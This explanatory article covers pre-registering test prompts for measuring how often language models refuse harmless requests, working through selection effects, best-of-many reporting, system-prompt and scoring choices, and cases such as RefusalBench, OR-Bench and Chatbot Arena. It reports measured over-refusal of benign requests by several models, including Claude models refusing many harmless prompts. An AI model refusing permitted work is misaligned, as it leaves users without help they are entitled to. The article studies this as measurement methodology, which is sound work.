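# Pre-registered probe sets: proving that evaluation prompts were fixed before a model was run

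## What is registered, and what the order of events can prove

Preregistering a probe set means fixing a list of test prompts and filing a dated record of it with an outside party before sending the prompts to a language model. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 38 of 100 harmless prompts. The developer accepts the count but asks when the evaluator chose the prompts, because someone who has already seen the answers can pick prompts to produce almost any figure.

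Each of the 100 prompts is a *probe*, a test prompt sent to a model to see whether it answers or refuses. The complete list is the *probe set*. The *scorer* is the rule, program or judging model that decides which responses count as refusals. The *refusal rate* is the share of responses that the scorer labels as refusals, here 38%. Two people can report different rates from the same 100 responses if one of them treats lecturing the user before helping as a refusal and the other does not.

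In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, and had a panel of judging models, usually three, label the responses. Each response received the most common label, or the most restrictive one if all three judges disagreed. This tie rule can only raise the refusal rate, so it is part of the scorer, and an evaluator has to fix it in advance, along with the prompts. Strict refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

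To answer the developer, the evaluator needs a record that predates the run. The evaluator first *freezes* the probe set and the plan for using it, putting them in a final form in which others can detect any later change. The evaluator then computes a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. The published hash is a *commitment*. It binds the evaluator to that file even while the file stays private, because nobody can in practice write a second file with the same hash. A *registry* is the service that accepts the commitment, dates it and keeps it where others can find it. Recording the plan in this way before carrying it out is called *preregistration*. When the evaluator later hands over the file, the developer can recompute the hash and check whether the 100 prompts in the report are the ones that were registered.

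### Where the practice comes from

Preregistration began in medicine. In most jurisdictions, researchers must register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and regulators must approve them, before the trial starts. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues trace the need for preregistration to the incentives of drug developers, who often hid or played down evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. Psychology adopted the practice when many of its own findings failed to replicate, and some of its journals and funders now require or reward it.

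Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues proposed pre-registration for machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Researchers in this field typically train a model on one part of a dataset and report how well it predicts another part. They would complete the first half of the proposed form before any training, stating the question, the data and the measure of success, and the second half after training but before touching the test data. Workshops at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had already used the term in 2020 and 2021, but for a heavier procedure in which reviewers accept a paper before its authors run the experiments. Hofman and colleagues ask only for a third party to timestamp a document.

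It is hard to say how widely AI evaluators have adopted this practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public documentation on 635 benchmarks and found the field for a preregistration link empty for all of them. This is weak evidence that nobody preregisters, because the figure reflects only what the data sources record, and the scheme deliberately leaves plans made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

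When researchers register a drug trial, the data do not exist yet, but a language model that is already on the market can produce data at any time. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that ordinary preregistration fails to protect studies of such models because a researcher can run a study, revise it, run it again and register it afterwards.

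### The timeline

In the case of the 38 refusals there are seven moments to place in order.

| Moment | What the evaluator does | Outside evidence of when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes candidate prompts | None |
| Pilot | Tries some prompts on a model to find faults in the wording or the scorer | None, unless the company hosting the model kept logs and will share them |
| Freeze | Fixes the final file and computes its hash | None; the time comes from the evaluator's own computer |
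| Registration | Sends the hash to a registry | The registry's date |
| Run | Sends the 100 probes to the model | Usually none beyond the evaluator's own logs |
| Scoring | Labels the 100 responses | None for the time, though others can repeat the labelling if they have the responses and the scorer |
| Publication | Reports 38% | The date of the public report |

Normally, only registration and publication carry a date that someone other than the evaluator vouches for. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and reports that the registration's timestamp precedes the manuscript's deposit as a preprint. Those two dates show that the registration came before the paper, but not whether the analysis was done before or after the registration.

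Some evaluators have no outside date for the registration either. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives a freeze time of 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026 for one study's plan, but states that the time is recorded only in a private repository and that nobody timestamped it independently. The published hash lets a reader check a copy of the plan, but not the freeze time. The record behind *LuthorSQL* (2026), a model that turns questions into database queries, also consists of the authors' own commit times. The paper discloses that for one run the registration and the results entered the repository together at 21:45, so even if every entry in the log is accurate, a reader cannot tell from it which came first.

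The pilot deserves more suspicion than any other row of the table, and evaluators disagree on whether it should come before or after registration. Thomas and colleagues pilot first and register afterwards. Carro, Burnell and colleagues put registration at step 3.2 and pilots at step 4.1 in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the online outline of their protocol, and ask evaluators to document any changes the pilot leads them to make. Weidener and colleagues report that they froze their prompt identifiers under a labelled version of their repository "prior to any model evaluation", but also that pilot runs helped them choose the standing instruction that accompanied every prompt. Both statements can be true if the pilot came after the freeze or used other prompts. Somebody judging a registration should ask which prompts the pilot used, on which model, and whether it ran before or after the freeze.

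### A latest date for the file, an earliest date for the run

A timestamp on a file's hash shows that the file existed no later than that time, but not how long it had existed. The command-line tool falsify, which is used to register evaluation plans, can check a *receipt*, a file that lets anyone verify a registration's date without trusting the registry. When the check succeeds, falsify prints that the registered plan existed no later than the stamped time, followed by a warning that this does not show that the run happened afterwards.

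Let F be the time the probe file was finalized, T the timestamp, R the start of the reported run and P the date of publication. The timestamp establishes that F ≤ T, and publication establishes that R ≤ P, since nobody can report a run that has not happened. These are both upper limits, so together they cannot show that F came before R. If the registry dated the evaluator's hash on Tuesday and the report came out on Friday, the run could still have taken place on Monday.

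Proving the order also requires a time E before which the run cannot have started. If E falls after T, then F ≤ T < E ≤ R, so the file was final before the run began.

A lower limit on the date of a run has to come from something that did not exist earlier, and sometimes that can be the model itself. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for deciding which future models would qualify. The first to qualify was xAI's Grok 4.20, released on 31 March. A member of the public cannot have run the study on that model before the 31st, six days after the timestamp. Staff at xAI or outside testers with early access could have, so the argument depends on who the evaluator is. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to run more cheaply, uses the same reasoning when it reports that one of its decision rules was fixed before the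 first compressed model existed, although the dates come from the study's own commits.

The model in this case was on the market before the registration, so its release date cannot show that the run came afterward. The evaluator needs other evidence of the earliest date the run could have happened, such as the hosting company's records. Such evidence is harder to get than a timestamp.

### The later-run claim and the no-earlier-run claim

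An evaluator who reports fixing the prompts before running the model is making two claims. The *later-run claim* is that the reported run took place after the commitment. The *no-earlier-run claim* is that the evaluator had not tried these probes on this model before committing.

The later-run claim can be true while the no-earlier-run claim is false. For example, on Monday an evaluator privately sends 300 harmless prompts to the model, which refuses 45 of them, or 15%. The evaluator keeps 38 of the refused prompts and 62 of the answered ones, registers those 100 on Tuesday, and runs them on Wednesday. If the model behaves as it did on Monday, it refuses 38. Every document in the file is genuine, since the hash matches, the registry's date is right, and the logs show a real run on Wednesday. But the reported refusal rate is 38%, two and a half times the rate on the original 300 prompts.

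The no-earlier-run claim is harder to support than the later-run claim. The later-run claim is about a single event, which leaves traces. The no-earlier-run claim is that no such event happened at any time since the model became available, on any account that the evaluator or a colleague could have used. A complete log of Wednesday's run is not evidence about whether there was a run on Monday. A complete log of one account for the whole week would be relevant evidence, but it could not rule out a run on a second account.

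Hofman and colleagues ask researchers on their form whether they have in any way previously accessed the test data. Others can hold a researcher to a written "no", and having to answer probably deters some people who would otherwise have left earlier access unmentioned. When six doctoral students tried out the form, one objected that people could simply lie about earlier experiments. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the proposal, agrees in her blog post about it, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*: "it's still an honor system."

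Registering before a model comes out works better and supports both claims, since an evaluator without early access cannot have tried anything on it. However, the evaluator has to wait, with a median of about ten days for the models that Thomas and colleagues tracked, and the result is about the next model when the question may have been about the current one. The evaluator can also still run trials on older models, and their influence can persist. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two labelling tasks for which they knew the right answer. When a prompt and settings had produced a false finding on one model, they produced it again on the next model in 6 of 23 cases on one task and 12 of 44 on the other. Refusals may not carry over at the same rate, but a rate of about a quarter is too high to ignore.

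### Claims that need other evidence

Suppose the evaluator could prove both claims. The developer would still have grounds to doubt the 38%.

Registration cannot rule out that the evaluator altered the results file. Tuesday's hash covers only the prompts and the plan, because Wednesday's responses did not exist yet. Somebody could later change 31 refusals to 38, and the hash would still match. The falsify tool has the same limit. If a user lowers the registered pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80 after locking the plan, the hashes no longer match and the tool reports tampering. But the user types in the measured value, and the tool has no earlier record to compare it with. Hashing the results as well would expose only edits made after that second hash.

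The result may also be wrong even if nobody tampered with it. A scorer that counts polite answers as refusals will do the same in a registered run. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) hashed its data, scorer and hypotheses before producing any model output on each of its external tests, but still found a flaw in its measurement along the way. It amended the plan for the third test, by its own account before reading any of that test's answers. The registration shows what was changed and when the paper says it was changed, but it could not have shown that the measurement was sound.

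Fixing the probes early does not make them a good choice. The developer could accept the whole timeline and still object that 70 of the 100 prompts concern household chemicals, or that several of them are not harmless. Hofman and colleagues point out more generally that a researcher can preregister a test on unrepresentative data, or a measure that is a poor stand-in for what matters. Refusal rate may be such a measure. In the comparison by Weidener and colleagues, Grok 4.20 was the best at telling benign requests from risky ones but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. An evaluator cannot measure that ability with a probe set that holds only harmless prompts.

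## How choosing probes after seeing the answers changes a refusal rate

Suppose an evaluator drafts 500 harmless probes and sends them to a model, which refuses 50, a refusal rate of 10%. The evaluator then keeps 100 probes for publication and discards the rest.

If r of the 100 published probes are ones the model refused, the published rate is r%, and the evaluator can set r anywhere from 0 to 50. Leaving out every refused probe gives 0%, keeping all of them gives 50%, and keeping 38 gives the figure that the developer disputed in the earlier example. In general, if a model refuses K of N drafted probes and the evaluator keeps n of them, the limits are:

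lowest rate = max(0, n − (N − K)) / n

highest rate = min(n, K) / n

If a model refuses a tenth of 1,000 draft probes, an evaluator can report a 100% refusal rate by publishing only the 100 it refused. Random selection would almost never produce such figures. Picking 100 of the 500 probes at random would give a rate between 5% and 15% about 19 times in 20. A rate of 38% would therefore look implausible to anyone who had the full draft, but readers see only the 100 published probes.

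The developer might rerun the 100 published probes to check the result. If the model refuses the same prompts every time, the second run gives the same rate as the first. This confirms that the model refuses these probes, but it doesn't show how the evaluator picked them, because that evidence is in the 400 unpublished probes. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about prompts that a researcher has tuned to get a result, which usually pass a rerun.

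A rerun does expose selection to the extent that refusals are random. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and the user can control how much with a setting called temperature. In the extreme case, the model has a 10% chance of refusing any of the 500 probes on any attempt. The 50 refused probes in the published set were then refused by chance, and the rate falls from 50% to about 10% on a second run. If the model instead always refuses 30 of the probes and refuses another 100 a fifth of the time, it still refuses 50 on average, but a published rate of 50% would fall only to about 36%.

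Real refusals seem closer to the stable case. For *OR-Bench*, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran two models at five temperatures. Claude 3 Haiku refused between 95.5% and 96.7% of the prompts, and Llama-2-7b between 85.4% and 87.4%. These are overall rates on prompts that many models were already almost certain to refuse, so they are weak evidence about borderline prompts. But an evaluator can remove most of the randomness by sending each probe several times and keeping only those that the model refuses every time.

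### The best of twenty sets

An evaluator can also get a misleading rate without removing a single probe from any set. Imagine a very large supply of prompts, of which the model refuses 10%. The evaluator draws 100 at random, measures the rate and, if it is disappointing, draws another 100. Each set is a fair sample, but the rates differ by chance. Their typical spread is the standard error, where p is the true rate and n the size of the set:

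SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03

This is 3 percentage points. In a bell-shaped distribution, the highest of 20 independent results lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

expected highest rate ≈ 0.10 + 1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.156

The bell curve is only an approximation here. An exact calculation gives 15.9%, so an evaluator who runs 20 sets and publishes the highest rate can expect to report about 16%. To find the chance that at least one set reaches 16%, let q be the chance that a single set does. For 100 probes and a true rate of 10%, q is about 0.040, so:

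P(at least one of 20) = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

The lowest of the 20 rates averages about 5%. A critic and a vendor could therefore run the same 20 sets on the same model and publish rates that differ by a factor of three. Someone who registers all 20 sets and reveals only the best one gets the same result, and the receipt for that set is still genuine.

For 16 refusals in 100 probes, the usual 95% margin is about 9% to 23%, so a reader who heeds the margin is not badly misled about this one model. Comparisons can mislead more, because one model's best of 20 may be compared with another model's only run. Larger sets help a good deal. With 1,000 probes in each set, the standard error is just under 1 point and the best of 20 averages just under 12%. Larger sets do not help against an evaluator who picks individual probes by their answers, because a larger draft set also contains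 more refusals to pick from.

### Smaller changes with the same effect

Edits that look like ordinary quality control can distort a refusal rate if evaluators make them after seeing the answers. The distortion can be the same as if they had sorted the refused prompts from the answered ones and chosen a rate, which probably few evaluators would do. Each example below starts from a fair run in which the model refused 10 of 100 probes, except the example of stopping early, in which such a run is cut short.

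| Change | Critic who wants a high rate | Vendor who wants a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping "ambiguous" probes | Drops 20 that the model answered: 10/80 = 12.5% | Drops 5 that the model refused: 5/95 = 5.3% |
| Rewording | Rewords 5 answered probes until the model refuses them: 15/100 = 15% | Rewords 5 refused probes until the model answers them: 5/100 = 5% |
| Stopping early | Stops after 20 probes if the model has refused at least 4: 20% or more | Stops after 20 probes if the model has refused none: 0% |
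| Adding a category | Adds 25 probes on a topic where the model refuses 15: 25/125 = 20% | Adds 100 probes on a topic where the model refuses none: 10/200 = 5% |

If the true refusal rate is 10%, the critic has about a 13% chance of being able to stop after 20 probes with a rate of at least 20%, and the vendor has about a 12% chance of being able to stop there with no refusals. Checking again after 40 and 60 probes raises the critic's chance but not the vendor's, because a run with no refusals after 40 probes already had none after 20.

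A vendor who drops probes to lower a refusal rate needs to drop far fewer than a critic who wants to raise it. If a model refuses 10 of 100 probes, removing five of the refusals roughly halves the rate, while the critic would have to remove 50 answered probes to double it. Readers of a vendor's report should therefore ask about even a handful of exclusions.

All four changes can be justified. A prompt that turns out to be harmful does not belong in a set of harmless ones, and an evaluator may notice this only when a model refuses it. But nobody then rereads the 90 answered probes as critically. If the evaluator applies one written rule to all 100 probes without looking at the answers, the exclusions may still be mistaken, but the answers will not have biased them.

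This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who expects a low rate will tend to find fault with the prompts that the model refused. Model providers also have commercial reasons to prefer one figure over another. Weidener and colleagues note that providers now compete openly on having fewer false refusals.

Changes outside the list of probes can affect the refusal rate even more. When Cui and colleagues added a standing instruction telling the models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 refused around 55% more of the harmless prompts, and Mistral Large refused around 10% more.

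### How far such choices can move a result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily a researcher could get a wrong conclusion by choosing among reasonable settings. They use "hacking" in the statistical sense. They studied the use of language models to label text for social science, not refusals. They took 37 labelling tasks from published research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 models do each task with five to seven prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

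They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels, which they treated as correct, and on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination showed a significant difference. In the cases where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it 98.1% of the time, and at least one reversed its direction 68.3% of the time. Using only the seven best models reduced the first two figures to 69.7% and 68.1%.

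These figures show what a determined person could find by searching roughly 90 to 126 combinations per task, not how often researchers do such a search. But the labels were unreliable even without a search. An arbitrarily chosen combination led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest.

For refusal rates, the result applies most directly to the scorer. A judging model that sorts responses into refusals and answers does this kind of labelling. An evaluator who tries several judges and instructions, then keeps the pair that gives the most welcome rate, has the same freedom as the researchers in this study. Researchers could also reach the correct conclusion for nearly every hypothesis, which helps explain why Baumann and colleagues think honest and manipulated analyses are almost impossible to tell apart afterwards. They recommend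 registering all the settings in advance and reporting the results from every one.

They also dropped ambiguous items in a safer way, by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed. This may have left easier texts, but the rule does not depend on the tested models' answers.

Something similar to choosing the best of 20 probe sets has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website that scores models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4.

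In this case the company varies the model and the visitors supply the prompts, but the arithmetic is the same. Let β̂ₖ be the measured score of version k. If the scores of N versions vary by chance around the same level, then for any N of at least 2:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ], with n = N

The best of several measurements is on average higher than a single measurement, even if no version is better than another. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so chance could easily produce that gap, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

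Outsiders cannot say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of its private versions. Their simulation does not settle this either, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The identical copies allow a rough estimate of the gain from luck alone. If the margins of error are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so a company can gain more by choosing among them, although some of that gain is a real improvement. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

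### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Medicine offers some evidence of how results change when researchers lose this freedom. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did (p = 0.0005). None of the earlier trials was on a public registry before publication, while all of the later ones were on ClinicalTrials.gov.

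A researcher who measures a dozen outcomes and names the main one afterwards is in much the same position as an evaluator who picks 100 probes from 500. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome, while all 25 of the later ones did. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Kaplan and Irvin point out that, if researchers had not had to declare an outcome in advance, they might therefore have reported a success in almost half of these trials, which would have been close to the earlier rate.

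Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift toward comparing treatments with effective drugs is an unlikely explanation. Industry funding would be expected to make results more positive, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some. Researchers probably hadn't begun to publish more of their failures, because nearly all trials of this size were published anyway. Kaplan and Irvin also doubt that good drugs had become scarce, since earlier trials had shown some promise for nearly all of the treatments.

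Two rival explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running the trials. All the trials after 2000 in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot draw a causal conclusion.

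Twelve of the 25 later trials in the study's table first received funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Researchers must have registered these trials after the work had begun, though possibly before anyone had seen the results. The study is therefore evidence about declaring an outcome before publication, which is a weaker condition than declaring it before the data exist.

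### Benchmarks that select prompts by refusal

One reasonable objection is that many respected benchmarks choose their prompts by how models respond. Researchers who study over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, would find very few cases in a random sample of ordinary prompts, so they look for prompts that models refuse. People who test how well models resist attacks likewise keep the attacks that work. If this is legitimate, it is not obvious why an evaluator should be forbidden to do the same.

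OR-Bench is a useful test of the objection because Cui and colleagues describe how they filtered its prompts. They had a model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming. They used a panel of three models to remove rewrites that were still harmful, leaving 80,000 prompts. From these they selected a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

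Part of that difference could come from the scoring, because Cui and colleagues scored the full set by searching for fixed phrases but had GPT-4 judge the hard subset. On samples from two other models, the two methods differed by only 2.4% and 1.2%, so most of the jump of almost 27 points is probably due to the selection. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their filter has "amplified" the results on the hard subset, and they recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Even 73% is not the rate an ordinary user would see, because the full set also consists of prompts written to provoke refusals.

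So the filter is legitimate for finding prompts that cause trouble and for checking whether a later model handles them better. But the resulting rate describes only the selected prompts, and presenting it as the model's refusal rate on harmless requests in general is misleading.

Selecting prompts because a particular model refused them can also be unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each refuse 50 of the same 500 prompts, including 10 that both refuse. An evaluator who keeps only the 50 prompts that A refused will report a refusal rate of 100% for A and 20% for B, even though both models refuse 10% of the full list. Keeping the 50 that B refused would reverse the two figures.

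Requiring three refusals, as Cui and colleagues did, spreads this effect over several models without removing it. On their full set, Llama-2-70b refused slightly less often than the two smaller models in its family. On the hard subset it refused more often than either, 96.0% of the time compared with 87.4% and 91.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the way they built the subset may have caused this. That would make sense if Llama-2-70b was one of the models whose refusals they counted.

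The same effect can make a newer model appear to have improved. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 43.8%. Anthropic's own tests also showed an improvement, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But a model that wasn't used to filter the prompts has an advantage over one that was, and we can't tell from these two figures alone how large that advantage is.

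Filtering prompts with a model that is not in the comparison can reduce the problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for text-to-image models in *OVERT*. They sent each candidate prompt to Chameleon-7B eight times and kept the prompts it refused more often than a threshold set for each category. They warn that this favours prompts Chameleon-7B tends to refuse, and they left that model out of their comparison. They say the other models are free of this particular bias.

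Cheng and colleagues have made the comparison fairer, but the rates are still not representative, because any model that tends to refuse the same things as Chameleon-7B will get a higher rate than it would on the unfiltered prompts. The filter did not make every model refuse, however. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one of the models they tested, refused almost nothing.

An evaluator can openly filter probes by response if they name the models used, state the threshold and report the refusal rate for both the unfiltered pool and the selected set. If the model under test was one of the filters, the evaluator can still register the selected probes and run them again afterwards. They could then truthfully claim that the second run came after registration, but not that the model had never been run on those probes before registration, because it was run on them during filtering.

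## What to fix before the first query

Even with a fair choice of probes, the refusal rate depends on what text the evaluator puts before each probe, how many times they send it, what they do when the server returns nothing, and which responses they count as refusals. Anyone who makes these decisions after reading the responses can change the rate without changing the probes, so a registration needs an entry for each decision.

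RefusalBench, the protein-design benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, has fuller documentation than most but still leaves some of these entries open. Its 141 prompts form 47 triples. Each triple sets roughly the same task for three targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a serious pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use, meaning the work could serve research or harm). The frozen prompts are stored under a tag in git, a version-control system that lets users set the dates themselves. The team says it had also fixed the judges and the labelling rules before the main run in May 2026.

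### The probes and their order

The record should hold the full text of every probe, including punctuation and line breaks, because an identifier may not be enough. Each RefusalBench prompt's identifier is a hash of only the task category, the risk tier, the database record and a random seed, so it would stay the same if somebody reworded the prompt. Only the git tag, which covers the prompt files, protects the wording. A registration needs hashes of the prompt text itself, like those Weidener and colleagues published for a separate, private set of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse.

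Readers also need the prompt text to check the evaluator's description of it. In the paper's sample triple, the benign and dual-use prompts name different structure-prediction programs. This probably makes no difference to refusals, but a reader who saw only the description "matched triple" would not know about it.

The order of the probes matters when several share a conversation, because each response depends on what came before. It matters little when the evaluator opens a new conversation for every probe, since the model cannot see the earlier ones. In both cases, order also matters if the run stops early. Suppose the model refuses 38 of 100 probes, all among the first 60. A run that stops after 60 gives a refusal rate of 63% instead of 38%. Shuffling the list once, before registration, makes such a skewed result unlikely.

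### The system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives ahead of the user's message. RefusalBench's system prompt began "You are a helpful computational biology research assistant" and went on to ask for complete answers. Weidener and colleagues then tried four alternatives on five of the models, using 36 of the prompts. The table gives the share of responses that were refusals.

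| Model | Original | No system prompt | Researcher told to use judgment | User described as a credentialed researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt | Range over the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 points |
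| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 35.6 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7 points |

An evaluator who did not fix this entry in advance could report almost any rate for Nova Pro between 0% and 87%. For models not made by Anthropic, most of the variation in the rate comes from the instruction to refuse when in doubt, which a reader would probably notice if the evaluator disclosed it.

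Anthropic's models look stable here partly because both Claude models refused every borderline or dual-use prompt, two thirds of the 36, under every system prompt. On the 12 benign prompts, Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% with no system prompt and 61.7% when the system prompt vouched for the user. Anyone testing harmless probes should expect a swing closer to those 20 points than to the 6.7 points across all 36 prompts.

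An evaluator who uses no system prompt should register that too, and say whether the request leaves the field out or sends it empty.

### The model and the route to it

The record should give the model's dated version, if the company offers one, because a company can change the model behind a product name. It should also name the service through which the evaluator reaches the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that nine countries and the European Union issued in July 2026, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One provider may accept shorter inputs, for example, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money.

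For refusals, the route can matter even more, because a provider may run a filter that blocks a request before the model answers. Weidener and colleagues reached their models through Anthropic's service, Amazon's and the reseller OpenRouter. They conclude that the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models apply to the whole access path and may not apply to the models themselves. An evaluator who registers only "Claude Opus 4.7" could try several routes and report whichever gives the result they want.

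Even a fixed model on a fixed route may not answer the same way twice. A busy server handles several requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. Occasionally this changes which word the model picks, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the word it rates most likely. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often the make-up of the batch changes a refusal label.

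On three small models, the automatic label changed with the batch in 0.51% of safety cases. A reviewer read 63 candidate cases and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as when a model refused both times in different words and the scorer mislabelled one refusal as an answer. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, though it relies on one person's reading. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. The cause seems to be arithmetic that varies with the batch. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on standard server software, 22 changed label, and none did after he switched on a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch.

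In a 100-probe test, these rates amount to between zero and three changed labels. That is small compared with the effect of a system prompt, but it matters to anyone who reruns the probes as a check. A developer who gets 37 refusals where the evaluator reported 38 has not shown that anyone cheated. Evaluators who run the model on their own machines can register the server software and its batch setting. Customers of a commercial service usually can't see the batch, and they should note this in the record.

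### Sampling, trials and retries

The sampling entry covers temperature, the maximum response length, and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. The length limit is easy to forget. If it is too low, the model may use it all up on reasoning and return no visible answer, and the scorer then has to score an empty response.

The number of trials per probe needs a rule for combining them. Suppose that the model has a 30% chance of refusing each of 100 probes on any attempt, and the evaluator sends each probe five times. The same responses give very different expected rates:

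| Rule for five trials | Expected refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all 500 responses that are refusals | 30% |
| Share of probes that the model refuses at least three times | 16% |
| Share of probes that the model refuses at least once | 83% |
| Share of probes that the model refuses every time | 0.2% |

Each rule has a reasonable use. Counting probes with at least one refusal, for instance, shows a company how many of its standard requests might sometimes fail. Weidener and colleagues use the first rule for their main rates and the second for some comparisons between models.

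Retries can do more damage. A program that resends any refused probe up to twice and keeps the last response would reduce the 30% to 2.7% if the attempts are independent. An evaluator might do this without meaning to cheat, because programs that query online services routinely retry after a failure. The record should allow a retry only when the server returns an error and no text from the model, and should cap the number of attempts.

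### Empty and filtered responses

Some queries return no response. RefusalBench lost six of its planned 13,395 responses to timeouts, too few to noticeably change its overall refusal rate, but six losses would matter in a run of 100 probes. If 38 of the 94 responses received are refusals, the refusal rate is 40.4% without the missing six, 38% if they count as answers and 44% if they count as refusals.

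Filter notices are a bigger problem, because a provider may send them often and on exactly the probes of interest. Weidener and colleagues record a notice as a direct refusal without showing it to the judges. On the 15 prompts that every model ought to refuse, Anthropic's four models refused every time, and every refusal was a filter notice. Had the team treated filter notices as missing data, it would have had no data for these models on those prompts instead of a 100% refusal rate.

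Their scoring rule seems right for a user, who gets no help either way. But it automatically gives every filtered response the reason code "safety policy". This may partly explain their finding that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carry that code, which they take as a sign that the provider uses a small set of stock refusals.

### What counts as a refusal

The judges in RefusalBench sorted responses into five classes: compliance, partial compliance (an answer that leaves out something substantial and says so), indirect refusal (a deflection or an answer to a different task), direct refusal, and non-responsive (off-topic, cut off or without content). Calculating a refusal rate from these labels requires deciding which classes count as refusals.

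The May 2026 version of the paper defines its headline measure in three ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive responses, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. According to a supplementary note, the main run counted all three types of response. The table applies each definition to the published shares and also includes the paper's "lenient" rate, which adds partial compliance. The last two columns show two models on the dual-use prompts only.

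| Classes that count as refusal | All models, all prompts | GPT-5.4 Mini, dual-use | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, non-responsive | 30.4% | 31.0% | 9.0% |
| Direct, indirect | 30.2% | 42.1% | 17.0% |
| Direct, indirect, non-responsive | 31.5% | 45.9% | 19.6% |
| Direct, indirect, non-responsive, partial | 47.3% | 67.2% | 83.9% |

The first three definitions give nearly the same overall rate, so the inconsistency has little effect on the headline result. It matters much more for individual models. Depending on the definition, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview either refuses about one dual-use prompt in eleven or fails to help fully with five in six. Weidener and colleagues report that their strict and lenient definitions rank the models in almost the same order. On the dual-use prompts, however, DeepSeek R1 ranks last under the strict definition and eleventh of 19 under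 the lenient one.

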